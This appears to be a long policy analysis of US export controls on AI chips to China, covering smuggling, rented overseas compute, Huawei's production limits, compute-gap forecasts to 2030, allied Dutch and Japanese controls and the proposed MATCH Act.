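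However, the three layers can fail together, because each depends on an American or allied company handling the work. A Chinese company that trains its own model on Chinese or smuggled chips evades all three, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights and runs it privately. The layers would mainly govern people who use American or allied services.

Chatham House still calls export controls "a key tool" and does not propose an agreement with China. It wants allied governments to coordinate their rules and complains that Washington has made planning difficult by relaxing controls on the H200 while Congress tried to tighten them. But its layers do not cover Chinese models running on Chinese-controlled hardware, and only Beijing can regulate those.

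### Triolo's case for narrower controls

Triolo's title refers to the Biden administration's promise to control only a few technologies (a "small yard") but to control them strictly (a "high fence"). Triolo argues that the controls kept expanding to more technologies because officials never settled what counted as advanced. In October 2022 BIS set the threshold for logic chips at the 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing generations, when leading factories were already at 7 and 5. Officials then changed the limits on AI chips each time Nvidia designed a product to fit them.

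Triolo finds the costs of the controls clearer than their gains. China has responded by requiring export licenses for rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, including those in American missile guidance systems. American engineers have had to leave Chinese chip factories, so the United States now knows less about what those factories can do. This matters for arms control because anyone trying to verify a limit on China's chips would want to know how many it can make.

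He would set the bar for "advanced" chips at Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generations, move the manufacturing threshold to 3 or 2 nanometres and drop the controls on memory. He would have BIS review its thresholds regularly with a panel of technical experts and stop spending effort on smuggled older chips. Above all, he wants Washington to accept that both countries have legitimate security reasons for export controls, and to show that it isn't trying to slow China's economy. He thinks Beijing would then be more willing to join talks on AI governance.

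A Rubin threshold would allow sales of Blackwell chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H200. If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, a Chinese developer that replaced every H200 with a B200 would gain nearly four months. That would erase more than half of a six-month American lead before China had agreed to anything.

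Another problem with a sliding scale is that it limits the quality of each chip but not how many China buys. Triolo himself observes that Chinese firms can get good enough results from larger numbers of weaker chips, so the scale would do little to hold China's total computing power at a chosen distance behind that of the United States.

He makes a stronger case that the controls sped up China's chip industry, but it is hard to know by how much. Beijing set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the first broad chip controls, so looser rules would not end its drive for self-sufficiency.

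### China's position on controls and AI governance

Beijing presents the American controls as an attack on its right to develop. After BIS announced the remote-access rule, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security, and development interests". Chinese officials had warned a week earlier that further limits on chips would disrupt global supply chains, The Indian Express reports.

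The same objection appears in China's proposals for AI governance. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. It also supports testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping them under human control and creating an international institution through the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published an action plan that combined work on safety with help for developing countries.

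These texts leave room for talks about dangerous AI, but they contain no ceiling on computing power and no provision for foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. China proposes a broad institution in which rich and poor countries would share technology and standards, whereas American supporters of arms control want verified limits. Conditional access would also conflict with the principle of equal rights if Washington set the conditions.

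Beijing also uses supply-chain controls. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them, and it expanded the system that October but later suspended the expansion. A senior Chinese trade official said that "we cannot have rare earths coming back to us in missile guidance systems". Triolo thinks China's policy is narrower than America's because it concentrates on military users. But by restricting exports to protect itself, Beijing has accepted part of Washington's argument, and the two governments could discuss which restrictions are legitimate.

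### Whether an agreement can come before leverage

Anyone who argues for agreement first has to explain why China would sign. For some limits this is easy. In 2024, Biden and Xi could affirm human control over nuclear weapons while the chip controls were in force, because neither had to give anything up.

An equal ceiling on computing power would constrain both countries, but it would constrain the United States more, since it has far more chips. That difference may be enough to persuade China to sign an agreement. Even Dodge and Hochberg think China would gain from such a limit. If so, Washington could secure China's signature by accepting the limit itself, without also offering Blackwell chips.

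Once an agreement was in place, the United States could use chip sales to deter cheating if it delivered the chips in instalments. If China could buy or make all the chips it wanted, the main US response to a violation would be to resume its own AI development, which might come too late. Instalments would give China future deliveries to lose. Suppose the agreement allowed China 1.2 million chips a year, delivered in monthly batches of 100,000. If inspectors found a violation after three months, China would have 300,000 chips, rather than the full 1.2 million it would have received in a single shipment.

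Selling chips in instalments would require Washington to keep its export controls in law and its licensing system running while it sold them. Both governments would also have to agree in advance on what counted as cheating, so that a dispute over tariffs could not stop the deliveries. In the H200 decision, Washington instead licensed the chips in return for a tariff, and Trump's announcement mentioned no Chinese commitment on AI.

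## How much the controls limit China's computing power, and for how long

Chinese companies get AI computing power in four ways. They import chips under US licences, buy smuggled chips, rent capacity in foreign data centres, and buy chips from Chinese makers. The US government can stop licensed sales simply by withholding licences, and it can make smuggling and renting harder. It can only slow Chinese chip production, by keeping chipmaking machines and memory out of China's factories.

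The Institute for Progress (IFP) had forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese companies would rent nearly a third of their advanced computing power overseas and get another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* gives the institute's estimates for late 2026 as nearly a quarter rented and a further fifth from smuggled chips.

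The smuggled share could fall that far even if every smuggled chip stayed in use. Suppose Chinese companies have 100 units of computing power today, 20 of them smuggled. If no more chips were smuggled, those 20 units would be 7 per cent of the total once it reached about 286. So if chips are counted the same way in both sets of shares, IFP expected China's computing power to nearly triple, at least, in little more than a year, and rented capacity to grow about fourfold.

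Analysts compare the sources by converting every chip into Nvidia H100s:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (TPP per chip ÷ 15,832)

An H200 counts as one H100 because it has the same total processing performance. The chips Huawei is making in 2026 average about 0.6 of an H100. Epoch AI thinks this measure probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips because it ignores memory and software.

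The table gives the latest estimates, which come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei and *Diversion and resale* (2026), ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 879,000 chips | US approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Everything smuggled up to the end of 2025 |
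| Rented capacity | about 1.2 million H100-equivalents | Capacity available in November 2026 |
| Domestic production | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's output in 2026 |

The rows can't be added into a total because they mix approvals, a year's production and stocks at different dates. Huawei also has Chinese competitors.

### Rented capacity

ChinaTalk's estimates of how much of China's computing power is rented have changed a lot. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and estimated that Chinese companies rented more than a third of it. In mid-November, *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the share at two-fifths. Soon afterwards, a new model lowered the estimate to about a fifth.

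The estimate of rented capacity has changed much less than the rented share. In April it was a third of 2.8 million, or about 930,000. In November it was 1.2 million, or a fifth of an implied total of about 6 million. The rented amount rose by less than a third, while the total more than doubled. Some of that increase comes from new chips and some from the new model. ChinaTalk calls the numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

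The one-fifth figure also understates how much renting contributes to the best models, because developers train those models on large clusters and much of China's domestic hardware is in smaller ones. Rented capacity makes up about a third of China's computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. That rented capacity roughly equals the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

Rented computing power was also about to grow. Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, agrees with the estimate that the rented share is now a fifth, but thinks it could have reached a third in 2027 as new data centres opened. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s into their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the amount of rented computing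 power.

BIS at least knows where to look, because about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. DayOne runs the two largest and gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS let ByteDance describe most of its work as recommending videos, the rule's exemption for recommendation systems would exempt much of the rented computing power.

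ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how many months it delays China in reaching a given amount of large-cluster computing power. Every ten percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops add a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The delay would be somewhat over six months if BIS stopped 60 per cent of that capacity, and a little over two months if it stopped 20 per cent. The lag in finished models would grow by less, because Chinese developers can still copy.

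Chinese customers might move to data centres in the United States, where BIS has few tools to stop them, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). In May, Carnegie suspected that the US government had deliberately left cloud access open to monitor Chinese companies and keep leverage for later.

### Diverted chips

Epoch's estimate of smuggling starts from indictments and press investigations. These document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025, which is almost exactly the bottom of Epoch's range. The range goes higher because investigators miss many cases. The median estimate of 660,000 would have been about a third of China's total computing power at the time.

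The think tank CNAS (2025) had similarly extrapolated from known cases, with a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Both estimates depend on a guess about how many smugglers get caught, and new cases can change them substantially.

Trade statistics provide evidence about smuggling that doesn't depend on arrests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $40,000 a chip, roughly the price of a new Nvidia B300, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips, or some 270,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two-fifths of Epoch's median estimate, from Malaysia alone. The total computing power would be smaller if the servers held older chips, which provide less of it per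 dollar. But customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the discrepancy is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

Smuggling may be easier to reduce than its past scale suggests. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, the analyst Sanders argues that location checks could cut it to "negligible levels" if Washington had the political will. He also thinks the controls work even with today's smuggling, because they make computing power much more expensive for China. But chips already in China would stay there, and a chip smuggled in 2025 will be useful for several more years.

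### Why 879,000 approvals brought in few chips

Chinese companies sought permission for 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them. If every approved chip had arrived, China would have gained at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Huawei will make in all of 2026.

Very few of the chips arrived in that period. In May, Reuters found that about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Forkast reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place".

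His statement is compatible with the licence records, because a licence permits a sale but doesn't show that one took place. When Congress released similar records for Huawei and SMIC in 2021, the Commerce Department said exporters used about half of all licences (Reuters, in Up News Info, *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*). They used far fewer this time because Beijing was holding back its own companies' purchases.

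Deliveries picked up after Kessler spoke. At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would amount to between 60,000 and 96,000 chips. That is around a tenth of what Washington had approved by May, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is harder to explain, because even at $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion, six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Either the reported figure is too high or it includes chips that Nvidia did not count as licensed sales to China. The true size matters because a stockpile this large could provide half as much computing power as Chinese companies rent in total, and Beijing could let the chips in at any time.

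Forecasts made before Beijing's restrictions now look too dramatic. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could permit sales of up to a million chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* warned that sales at the full cap would add over 250 per cent to China's projected 2026 processing power. If the cap was about a million chips, that projection was only about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch now thinks Huawei alone will make twice as many. Unlimited sales would still have made a great difference. The Institute for Progress calculated that they could cut the American advantage in newly produced computing power from at least 21-fold to 6.7-fold or less.

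### What the market shares hide

TrendForce, a market-research firm, expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). As recently as December 2025, TrendForce had forecast about 50 per cent.

But if Chinese companies make 90 per cent of the high-end chips sold in China in 2026, the country would get slightly fewer new ones than in 2025. TrendForce expects Chinese companies' shipments of these chips to grow by a little over 83 per cent. For every 100 sold in China in 2025, Chinese companies made 45, so in 2026 they would make about 82. If that is 90 per cent of the market, the total would be about 91. Chinese companies would have replaced most, but not all, of the missing imports.

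IDC, another research firm, reports very different figures. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), IDC found that Nvidia supplied 34 per cent of the 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and Huawei 28 per cent. IDC covers AI chips for data centres in general, while TrendForce looks at high-end chips. Jensen Huang had said in May that Nvidia's share was zero, but he was presumably speaking of the advanced chips that need a licence, and Nvidia also sells China weaker products that don't. IDC did not say whether it had counted smuggled chips.

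These shares don't measure computing power. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of one to four. Because Nvidia's chips are faster, the ratio in computing power is about one to 26, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower IFP estimate for Huawei of 1 to 2 per cent of the American total.

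Outsiders have underestimated Huawei's chip production before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a deliberately extreme case, double the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei made about that many. The paper's main conclusion, that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, still held because Nvidia was growing too. Even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, it would produce only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

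### Memory, yields and machines

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than anything else at present. Epoch worked out Huawei's 2026 production by asking what memory each type of chip would use:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make in volume |
| 430,000 Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
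| 80,000 Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. Half the chips avoid the problem by using slower memory, which is good enough for the first stage of answering a user's question but not for work that moves a lot of data.

CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of what CXMT makes is usable. If CXMT solved its manufacturing problems, it could get up to five times as much usable memory from the same factory, so forecasts of Chinese memory supply could be badly wrong in either direction.

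Epoch expects that more memory alone would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. It estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would limit Huawei to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much memory as before, but its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

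Then there is the silicon itself. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet scanners and has to draw fine patterns in several passes with older machines. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and TSMC fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to stay about twice as dense through 2030. Huawei can make up for some of this with larger chips, but larger chips fail more often. In a standard model, the share of chips without a defect is

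Y = e^(−D × A)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D the number of defects per square centimetre. Huawei went from pieces of silicon of about 6.65 cm² in the 910C to about 4 cm² in the 950. If D were 0.2 (an assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish the figure), the share of good pieces would rise from 26 to 45 per cent. Huawei would waste much less silicon, but each piece would have room for fewer transistors.

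SMIC hopes to compensate for its lower quality with higher volume. It wants to quintuple its most advanced production in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and reach half a million by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Its success depends on imported machines. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the analyst Nick Brown points out that China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025, the older scanners that SMIC uses for its advanced chips. If China keeps buying them at that rate, Brown thinks it could come close to the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade, or even catch up. Epoch expects no such recovery by 2030, but both could be right because Brown is looking further ahead. China's prospects in the 2030s depend heavily on these machines, which the Netherlands and Japan can still refuse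 to sell.

Chips are a bigger obstacle to building data centres in China than money or electricity. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as the leader in energy and the rich democracies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Huawei has put many of its new chips into a huge site in Inner Mongolia, which still has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American data centre. The same article reports that DeepSeek has limited the use of its chatbot since mid-November to free up chips for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July, after releasing a popular model. Successful American companies ration their products too, so rationing alone does not show how much the controls hurt. But engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot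 and Alibaba also blame a lack of chips for slower research.

### Rhodium's forecasts to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) estimates how the compute gap would change under two US policies. The gap is the computing power installed in the United States divided by the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

Under what Rhodium calls a transactional policy, Donald Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the big US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress act against remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the H200 licences. For each policy, Rhodium considers a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense without action against smuggling and unregulated renting.

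| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x (up from 6x) | 17x | 5x |

The ratios are easier to compare as fractions of American computing power. A gap of 17x means that China has 6 per cent as much as the United States, 5x means 20 per cent and 3x means 33 per cent. By 2030, strict enforcement reduces China's computing power by 14 per cent of the American total if Chinese production is weak, and by 13 per cent if it is strong. Strong production adds about the same amount under either policy. On Rhodium's figures, American policy and Chinese production matter about equally in 2030, though policy matters far more in 2027.

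The strong expansion would be hard to achieve. Under strict enforcement, China would have to go from a twelfth of American computing power to a fifth in three years, without rented or smuggled chips. If American computing power quadrupled in that time, China's would have to grow almost tenfold, a factor 2.4 times as large. Epoch's figures on memory make the weak expansion look more likely, unless China gets much more foreign memory or CXMT's yields improve quickly.

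Rhodium thinks Washington will probably take an inconsistent course between the two policies without fully adopting either, held back by fear of Chinese retaliation and by changing influence in the White House, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. It also says that the value of a larger gap depends on how AI develops. If AI systems that build their own successors give a decisive advantage to whoever has them first, the difference between 7x and 12x in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens by 2030. If their effects build up gradually, the later figures matter more.

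### Checking the 2027 figure

IFP's forecast gives a way to check Rhodium's jump from 6x to 12x. If the United States removes a fraction r of China's computing power, a gap of G becomes

G ÷ (1 − r)

IFP expected renting and smuggling to supply about 40 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Losing all of that would widen a 6x gap to 10x (6 ÷ 0.6). For the gap to reach 12x, China would have to lose half its advanced computing power. Rhodium also assumes that the H200 licences are withdrawn, which could explain the difference between 10x and 12x.

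The match may be partly luck, because the two institutes may be measuring different things. IFP's share refers to advanced computing power, while Rhodium's gap refers to all the computing power available to Chinese companies. If 40 per cent of the advanced computing power were only 25 per cent of the total, the gap would rise to 8x. Enforcement will also be imperfect. If it stopped half of the 40 per cent, the gap would be 7.5x.

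Other published gaps differ even more, mainly because they compare different things:

| Gap | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | Computing power in the United States and everything available to Chinese companies, 2027, without strict enforcement | Rhodium Group |
| about 16x | American and Chinese AI computing power, late 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| 21x to 49x | Computing power produced in 2026, without exports to China or smuggling | Institute for Progress |
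| about 26x | Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026 | Epoch AI |
| 30x or more | Computing power in the United States and Chinese-designed chips in China, October 2026 | ChinaTalk |

A gap in production shows how chip stocks are likely to change rather than how large they are now. It also leaves out the imported, smuggled and rented chips that Chinese developers currently rely on. The lower ratios are therefore the better guide to what China can train today, while the higher ones suggest what would happen if the United States cut off every source except China's own production.

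### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

The benefit of strict enforcement in Rhodium's forecasts depends heavily on whether Huang is right that controls help Huawei. If strict enforcement causes the strong expansion of Chinese production, and a transactional policy would have kept it weak, the gap in 2030 is 5x under either policy, and strict enforcement gives Washington only a few years of wider advantage. If China expands at the same pace under either policy, strict enforcement also leaves a much larger gap in 2030.

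Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told The Wall Street Journal that Beijing had already decided to steal the technology, build it or both. IFP also expects China to back its chip industry regardless of American export policy. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". Rui Ma, who founded the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could still speed up that effort by making Chinese technology companies take chip development more seriously, though she doesn't expect quick results. Beijing's plan to make its own chips predates the controls, but the controls may have changed how fast companies carry it out.

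If American restrictions were the main reason for China's drive for self-sufficiency, Washington's offer of the better H200 chips should have weakened it. Instead, Beijing limited the imports, and TrendForce raised its forecast of the Chinese share from 50 to 90 per cent. The shift in 2026 was therefore mostly Beijing's choice. But the offer followed three years of controls, which may already have convinced Chinese leaders that they could not rely on American suppliers. In that case, the early restrictions did speed up the drive, and relaxing them could not undo the effect.

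Chinese companies behave differently from their government. They asked for 3.4 million American chips, so many would evidently have bought from Nvidia if both governments had let them. Without those chips, they have had to adapt. DeepSeek is training its next model on Huawei hardware, and Alibaba's chief executive expects its Qwen models to rely more on the company's own chips. The controls have probably sped up work on software for Chinese chips, which will make those chips more useful however many there are.

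More demand does not immediately produce more chips, though. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill because it lacks memory and manufacturing capacity, and the price of its 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 per cent. Higher prices can pay for new factories, but SMIC and CXMT need years to build them and foreign machines to equip them. If the November rule does speed up production, most of the effect will come towards the end of the decade.

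Market shares are poor evidence of whether a ban on Nvidia's sales helps Huawei, because Huawei's share can change even when its sales don't. The investment bank Bernstein forecast in January 2026 that Huawei would have 55 to 60 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market if Nvidia could not sell the H200, and 45 to 48 per cent if it could, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. If H200 sales made the market a quarter larger, Huawei's share would fall from 57 to 46 per cent even if it sold the same number of chips.

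A better test would compare products that the United States restricted with similar ones that it left on sale. If China was replacing both with domestic ones at the same rate before October 2022, but replaced the restricted products faster afterwards, the controls probably caused the difference. If the two rates remained equal, Beijing's plan is the better explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because Washington tends to restrict what is hardest to copy, which would hide some acceleration, and because Chinese companies may have begun replacing unrestricted products that they expected to lose.

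The remote-access rule offers a simpler test of whether controls speed up China's own chip production. SMIC, CXMT and Huawei had made expansion plans before 16 November 2026. If they raise their investment and equipment orders well beyond those plans in 2027, and produce more chips than planned in 2028 and 2029, Huang will have a strong case. If they only meet the old targets, or miss them because they can't get enough machines, the rule will have taken computing power from China without speeding up the domestic production meant to replace it.

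## What the United States can do alone and where it needs allies

SMIC needs lithography scanners from the Netherlands and Japan to expand, so the US government cannot decide by itself how fast Chinese chip production grows. It has far more control over finished AI chips, because American companies design nearly all the best ones. In talks about AI, American negotiators could therefore offer China Nvidia's chips, or refuse them, without other governments' agreement, but they would need Dutch consent to promise lithography scanners.

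### Where American companies are enough

The United States can cut off a buyer without allies' help if the buyer has no good foreign substitute. This is true of Nvidia's and AMD's processors, since no company outside the United States sells comparable ones in large numbers. It is also true of chip-design software from the three makers that Washington briefly restricted in 2025.

The United States accounted for 41 per cent of the value added in the chipmaking equipment industry in 2024, according to one breakdown, and Europe and Japan for 24 per cent each. But control depends less on a country's share of the industry than on whether other suppliers can replace its machines. A factory needs every type of machine, so a country can stop production if it makes even one type that nobody else can supply. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition and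 can take some of the orders they lose, but no company can replace ASML in extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

| Step | Main suppliers | Can the United States stop supply alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | Yes |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Yes |
| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Partly |
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon | Only by regulating foreign firms |
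| Light-sensitive resists and other materials | Mostly Japanese firms | No, except through foreign firms' American ties |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Only through TSMC's need for American tools and customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Only Micron's share directly |

Soon after the United States introduced the October 2022 controls, an American official told Reuters that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join.

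Washington has three ways to involve other countries. It can regulate their companies directly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. The rule needs no other government's consent, but it works only on firms that depend on the United States, such as ASML, which makes its light sources in San Diego. Washington can also negotiate matching controls, which each ally writes into its own law and enforces itself. Or it can form a supply group, whose members invest in one another's factories and mines and give each other preferential access. The three can be combined, and allies often negotiate matching controls under the threat of the foreign direct product rule.

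### What allied law permits

In March 2025 Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston compared allied export laws with American ones in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. CSIS is a Washington think tank. The two researchers distinguish four types of control:

| Control on | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | BIS can add goods and restrict them for China alone | Can add goods, but generally do not single out China |
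| Named buyers | Entity List | EU countries must use sanctions law; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Particular uses | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Help from citizens and companies | Includes supporting advanced chipmaking in China | Export law covers only help with weapons of mass destruction |

South Korea and Taiwan partly fill the last gap with other laws. South Korea has used an act on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China, even when the technology had no direct link to weapons.

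A control that covers only listed goods is easy to get round. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to export several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule.

Allies' laws only partly explain why they have done less than the United States. To restrict chipmaking machines, the Dutch government used a clause in EU law that lets members control unlisted goods for public security, and Japan used a 1949 foreign trade act. Both could have restricted the machines before October 2022 but chose to do so only after American diplomats pressed them. Allen and Goldston therefore treat willingness and the capacity to enforce as separate problems from legal authority.

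The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, is of little use here. It adds items only by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block any addition. It usually adds items once a year, and even in favourable circumstances an addition can take up to three years. The founding document also says the arrangement will not target any state or group of states.

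### The Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

The Netherlands and Japan announced in March 2023 that they would restrict exports of more chipmaking equipment, after reports of a three-way deal with the United States. Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of equipment took effect in July. The Dutch requirement took effect in September and covered ASML's best deep-ultraviolet machines, which use longer-wavelength light than its extreme-ultraviolet models.

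Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. Customs data analysed by the *Financial Times* show that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 per cent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The new Dutch and Japanese controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still help advanced Chinese factories. He said neither country would restrict named Chinese companies, as the US Entity List does, or control supplies to Chinese firms that make chipmaking equipment. According to Reuters, Japan also did not presume that it would refuse licences.

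Emily Kilcrease of the think tank CNAS argued in 2023 that a targeted American strategy on chips needed allied cooperation. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) revisited that argument and judged the three-way alignment a political success, because three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the established regimes, to deal with a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations, a clear security justification, and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by working with Europe and Japan on sanctions against Russia. But she called the deal "a single tactical victory" and noted that the two allies never matched every American control.

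The Dutch government has since expanded its controls somewhat. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older models of deep-ultraviolet immersion scanner that BIS had been controlling through its own rules, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment.

The December 2024 rule on foreign chipmaking machines exempted the Netherlands and Japan in return for this kind of cooperation, so their own governments, rather than the United States, regulate their companies' exports of these machines. The rule did not exempt South Korea, though CSIS expected it to qualify later if it adopted equivalent controls. Until then, the American rule covered South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when they were sold from South Korea.

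The largest remaining gap is servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even machines they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet scanners, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A ban on sales would keep that number from growing, while a ban on servicing would gradually affect all the existing scanners, because they need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment.

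### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps by law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main restrictions in the early text. The first would ban exports of immersion scanners to anyone in China. The second would presume refusal of licences for equipment, parts and servicing going to five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would automatically cover their subsidiaries and affiliates, so the companies could not avoid it by using a new name. The sponsors dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching machine.

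The bill would also give the Commerce Department 60 days to identify the equipment and factories, with help from other agencies, and American diplomats 150 days to get equivalent controls from the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version allows a conditional extension of up to 90 days. If talks failed, the department itself would have to restrict the foreign equipment. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and could be extended to 28 August.

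Eastland reported that by 4 December the bill was set to join the Chip Security Act in the defence package awaiting a vote, and that negotiators had softened one provision. ASML and other foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than being barred outright. This could spare ASML much of the commercial damage, but it does little to address the Dutch objection of principle, since American officials would decide whether a Dutch company may service the machines it made.

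Dutch ministers have made that objection publicly. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, referring to the town where ASML is based. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was trying to stop the bill, and the European Commission and Germany oppose it too. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

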